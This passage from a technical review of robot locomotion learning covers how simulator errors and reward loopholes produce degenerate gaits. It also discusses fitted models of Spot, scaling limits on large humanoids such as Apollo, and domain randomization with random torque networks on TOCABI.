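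The detailed simulation was inaccurate, which weakens this result as evidence against realism. Boston Dynamics does not publish Spot's leg controller, so the team used a different one in simulation. Unlike the real controller, it could become unstable at high speed, and the policies learned to move slowly. The detailed simulation also ran so slowly that its policies trained on about a tenth as much experience as those in the simple simulation, which could explain much of the gap by itself. When the team measured how far the real Spot's movements differed from its commands and added those errors to the simple simulation, path efficiency rose from 83% to 89%. Truong and colleagues exempt low-level walking controllers from their conclusion, since a policy that controls the legs directly can't learn without leg physics.

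The premise that realistic models contain smaller errors is therefore most reliable for values that someone has measured. Most Menagerie values are nominal, but a nominal value can still be much better than a default. A real motor's rotor always has some inertia, so any positive guess below twice the true value is closer to the truth than MuJoCo's default of zero. The same reasoning applies to joint friction. For properties without an obviously wrong default, such as the softness of a foot, a precise-looking number in the file may be no better than the default.

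### Errors where training looks

In the earlier example of choosing among many gaits, halving the simulator's errors halved the overestimate of the best gait's return. That example assumed the errors shrink for every gait. But a model can become more accurate for ordinary walking and stay wrong for the unusual motions that occur during training.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined a simulator with this weakness. The simulator is a neural network that predicts the next state of the quadruped ANYmal D from its recent states and joint commands, then starts the next prediction from that one. Singh trained policies inside many versions of the simulator and tested them in a hand-built MuJoCo model of the robot.

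Three of the versions were trained on a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking, and they were accurate on parts of the recording held back from training. Policies trained inside them earned returns of 3.8 to 5.1 there, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the simulator its developers had released. In MuJoCo, the three high-scoring policies fell in every test, while the policy from the released simulator fell in 10% of them. The recording contained no falls, so the networks almost never predicted one. The policies had moved into states far from anything in the recording, where the networks' errors raised the policies' returns.

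Singh then made 18 copies of the released simulator and trained each a little further on data from the MuJoCo model, which should have brought them closer to the physics of the test. All 18 became better at predicting the robot's state 1 and 8 steps ahead (8 steps is 0.16 seconds), but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. Across the 18 copies and the original, the more accurate simulators tended to produce worse policies, with a rank correlation of about −0.4 between accuracy at 8 steps and quality of walking. The policies from the three most accurate copies all failed to walk.

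Accuracy over 100 steps, or two seconds, had a correlation of +0.16 with walking, with an interval too wide to tell whether accuracy helped. Running the developers' own walking policy inside each simulator and measuring how well it still followed its commands did rank the simulators well (+0.79), but this test may only measure how much a copy differs from the simulator in which that policy learned. All the copies came from one original, Singh's main preplanned tests were inconclusive, and no policy ran on a real robot.

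The result applies less directly to Menagerie, because these simulators are learned networks rather than MJCF files. A network can predict any motion outside its training data, including a robot that never falls. MuJoCo applies the same laws of motion to every gait, whatever values the file contains. Correcting a leg's mass in the file improves predictions for somersaults as well as walking, unless the old value was cancelling out another error. This makes the premise about smaller errors more plausible for physical models, although a good fit to recorded walking doesn't prove that the model is accurate for unrecorded motions.

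In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) corrected eight constants in a simulation of Spot by fitting them to data from the real robot. Two were joint friction for the hips and the knees, and six described the knee motors' torque-speed envelope. The team compared how often each joint position, joint speed and command occurred over whole simulated and real runs. A moment-by-moment comparison would not have worked well, because small differences grow until the two runs no longer correspond, and because Spot's sensors don't measure everything needed to start both from the same state.

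One of their measures was the Wasserstein distance. For a single quantity x it is

W = ∫ |F_real(x) − F_sim(x)| dx,

where F(x) is the share of samples at or below x. If every simulated knee speed were 1 radian per second too high, W would be 1 radian per second. The other measure, maximum mean discrepancy, transforms the samples into a larger set of features and compares the averages. A search algorithm tried 10 sets of values in each of 100 rounds and kept those that made simulation and robot most alike.

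A policy trained with the fitted values ran at 5.2 metres per second on a real track, up from 3.7 for the team's earlier policy. The scripted running test used for the fit commanded only 4 metres per second, so the values remained useful above that speed. The model still had one known error, the omission of limits on how Spot distributes electrical power, and at speed the real legs swung forward more slowly than the simulated ones. Miller and colleagues don't compare the two policies' returns in training, so the gain is evidence of better transfer but doesn't show whether exploits were part of the earlier problem.

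### Loopholes that survive correct physics

A perfect simulator would rule out simulator exploits but not reward loopholes. For example, when the Go1 is used in the Ant task, the penalty on target angles favours stiff legs.

Better physics can even make a loophole more attractive. Here are some invented returns for a robot that earns points for speed and for staying upright:

| Behaviour | Crude model | Accurate model |
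|---|---|---|
| Running on impossible torque | 15 | 4 |
| Running as the designer intended | 12 | 9 |
| Standing still | 10 | 10 |

In the crude model, training favours the exploit. The accurate model removes it, but its realistic motor limits also slow the intended run. Standing still now gets the most reward, because the limits don't affect a robot that doesn't move.

Singh encountered a milder form of this problem. Policies from two badly damaged versions of the simulator stood still regardless of the command, but their MuJoCo returns of 9.9 and 9.7 ranked third and fourth among nine versions. Policies that tried to walk and fell scored far lower. More accurate physics would not have changed this ranking much, because a real robot can also stand still. Singh added a score for following the commanded speed and turning rate. Standing still scored 0.069 on it, and the developers' walking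 policy scored 0.942.

Designers' practices support the same conclusion. Even with a fitted model of Spot, Miller and colleagues kept 13 reward terms for style and smoothness, including penalties for slipping feet, hard footfalls and sudden changes of command. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) note in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* that a humanoid's many joints allow many lopsided or unstable gaits, which researchers usually prevent by shaping the reward or having the robot imitate a recorded motion. The team gave its own policies a target path for each swinging foot. Without it, the robot moved jerkily and off balance, especially when walking sideways.

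Some of those reward terms may be there to suppress exploits that a better model would remove. PACE's fitted models worked with a short four-term reward, which is some evidence for this. Nobody has counted how many degenerate behaviours are exploits and how many are loopholes, and the split probably depends on the model. The reward from a loophole is limited by what the body can physically do, while the reward from an exploit can grow with the model's error. Exploits plausibly dominate in a body as strong as the Ant's. In a model with sensible motors and contacts, exploits gain less reward, so loopholes should make up a larger share of the remaining degenerate behaviour. The premise that most degenerate behaviour comes from model errors is therefore weakest for models that are already good.

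### The cost of realism

Realistic rules can make training harder. For example, Monaci and colleagues' agent without pre-trained vision learned less when it had to stop at walls. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that large humanoids have a similar problem with their motors. Several of them work at Apptronik, which makes the humanoid Apollo.

Early in training, a policy explores by adding random variation to its target angles. In a light robot this makes the legs stutter, and the stutter soon turns into quick little steps from which the robot learns to stand and walk. A heavy robot needs stiff position gains to hold itself up against gravity. If an engineer makes every part of a robot c times as large, its mass grows as c³ and its limbs as c, so the required stiffness kₚ grows as c⁴. The torque of its motors, τ_max, grows only as c³. The error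 in joint angle at which a motor reaches its limit therefore shrinks:

τ_max / kₚ ∝ 1/c.

In the Go2 file, a motor reaches its limit when the target is 0.48 radians from the joint's current angle. For a robot twice the size, that distance would be 0.24 radians. If random targets have a standard deviation of 0.3 radians around the current angle, the Go2's motor reaches its limit 11% of the time and the larger robot's 42%. Once a motor is at its limit, moving the target further away has no effect, so the policy learns less from trying it. Lower gains would make learning easier, but the policy would then transfer poorly to the real robot.

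Tuning a model also has an organizational drawback. Values fitted in one simulator may not work in another because the engines differ. A team that has spent months tuning a model tends to stay with that engine even when another would suit its research better. Morgenstein and colleagues call this simulator lock-in.

Their remedy uses two simulations. A policy first learns in an idealized version of Apollo in Isaac Lab, with low gains and no joint friction, delay, torque limits or speed limits. At the same time, a second network learns to predict the robot's next posture. A new policy then trains in a MuJoCo model that the team has checked against the hardware, and earns reward for matching the predicted postures. This new policy runs on the real Apollo.

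The idealized simulation has many errors to exploit, but the MuJoCo model filters out motions that need impossible torque, because the second policy can only approximate them. It doesn't filter out an awkward gait that exploits a loophole if real motors can perform it. The second policy can easily copy that gait and earns reward for doing so. The position paper presents one case study and doesn't compare the result with a policy trained in the MuJoCo model from the start, so the benefit is unmeasured.

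### Making errors unreliable

Domain randomization offers another way to discourage exploits, because a policy can't depend on an error that changes from one episode to the next. Suppose an exploit adds g to the return in versions of the simulator that contain a certain error and subtracts c in the others. If a share p of the versions contain it, the exploit pays on average only when

p > c / (g + c).

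With a single fixed model, the error is always present, so any exploit that gains points raises the score. With several versions of the model, an exploit that gains 3 points when it works and loses 6 when it fails raises the average score only if more than two-thirds of the versions contain the error.

Randomization protects only against exploits that depend on properties someone thought to vary. If the shins pass through each other in every version, varying mass or friction will not discourage crossed legs. Bao and colleagues warn that wide variation can make policies overly cautious and that choosing the ranges is still largely guesswork. In Muratore and colleagues' tests, one randomized method, EPOpt, did better under difficult conditions such as low friction but somewhat worse under nominal ones.

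Cha and colleagues try to cover more kinds of error at once. They start from the fact that a wrong parameter has the same effect on the motion as an extra torque in a correct model. If a link carries an unmodelled mass Δm at a distance r from the joint, for example, gravity adds a torque of

Δm g r cos q

that the model lacks, where q is the link's angle above horizontal. Randomizing the mass changes the size of this torque but not its form. A springy gearbox adds a torque of a different form, and no choice of mass, friction and damping will generally reproduce it.

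The team therefore added torques from small, untrained neural networks. These networks, whose weights are drawn at random for each episode, turn the robot's current state into disturbances of up to 50 newton metres at each joint. Half of the simulated robots trained with these disturbances and half without. The table compares the resulting policies with ordinary domain randomization on TOCABI, a 1.8-metre humanoid weighing about 100 kilograms.

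| Test | Domain randomization | Random torque networks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success, usual parameter ranges | 94.1% | 99.7% |
| Simulated success, wider ranges | 89.5% | 98.4% |
| Speed with springs added to the joints (0.8 m/s commanded) | 0.00 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Soft, uneven simulated ground | All three policies fell within 6 seconds | All three walked for the full minute |
| Real robot on a thick gym mat | Every policy fell | Every policy crossed it |

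On the laboratory floor, the two methods followed commands about equally well. In simulation, the new method was ahead within the parameter ranges that the domain-randomization policies had trained on, and its lead grew when the ranges were wider. The comparison may slightly overstate the new method's advantage, since the domain-randomization policies reached only 0.42 metres per second in the spring test even before the team added the springs. Those policies might have done better if their ranges had been chosen better. The experiment measures robustness and doesn't test whether either method removed an exploit. Random torques should make it harder for a policy to depend on a precise error in the simulated motors, but they would not stop a leg from passing through another leg.

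Fidelity and randomization work well together because they suit different properties. Bao and colleagues recommend fitting the model first, then varying each parameter only as far as the uncertainty of the fit requires. Miller and colleagues did much the same with Spot, fixing joint friction and torque limits at their fitted values and varying ground friction and body mass, which change with the surface and the load.
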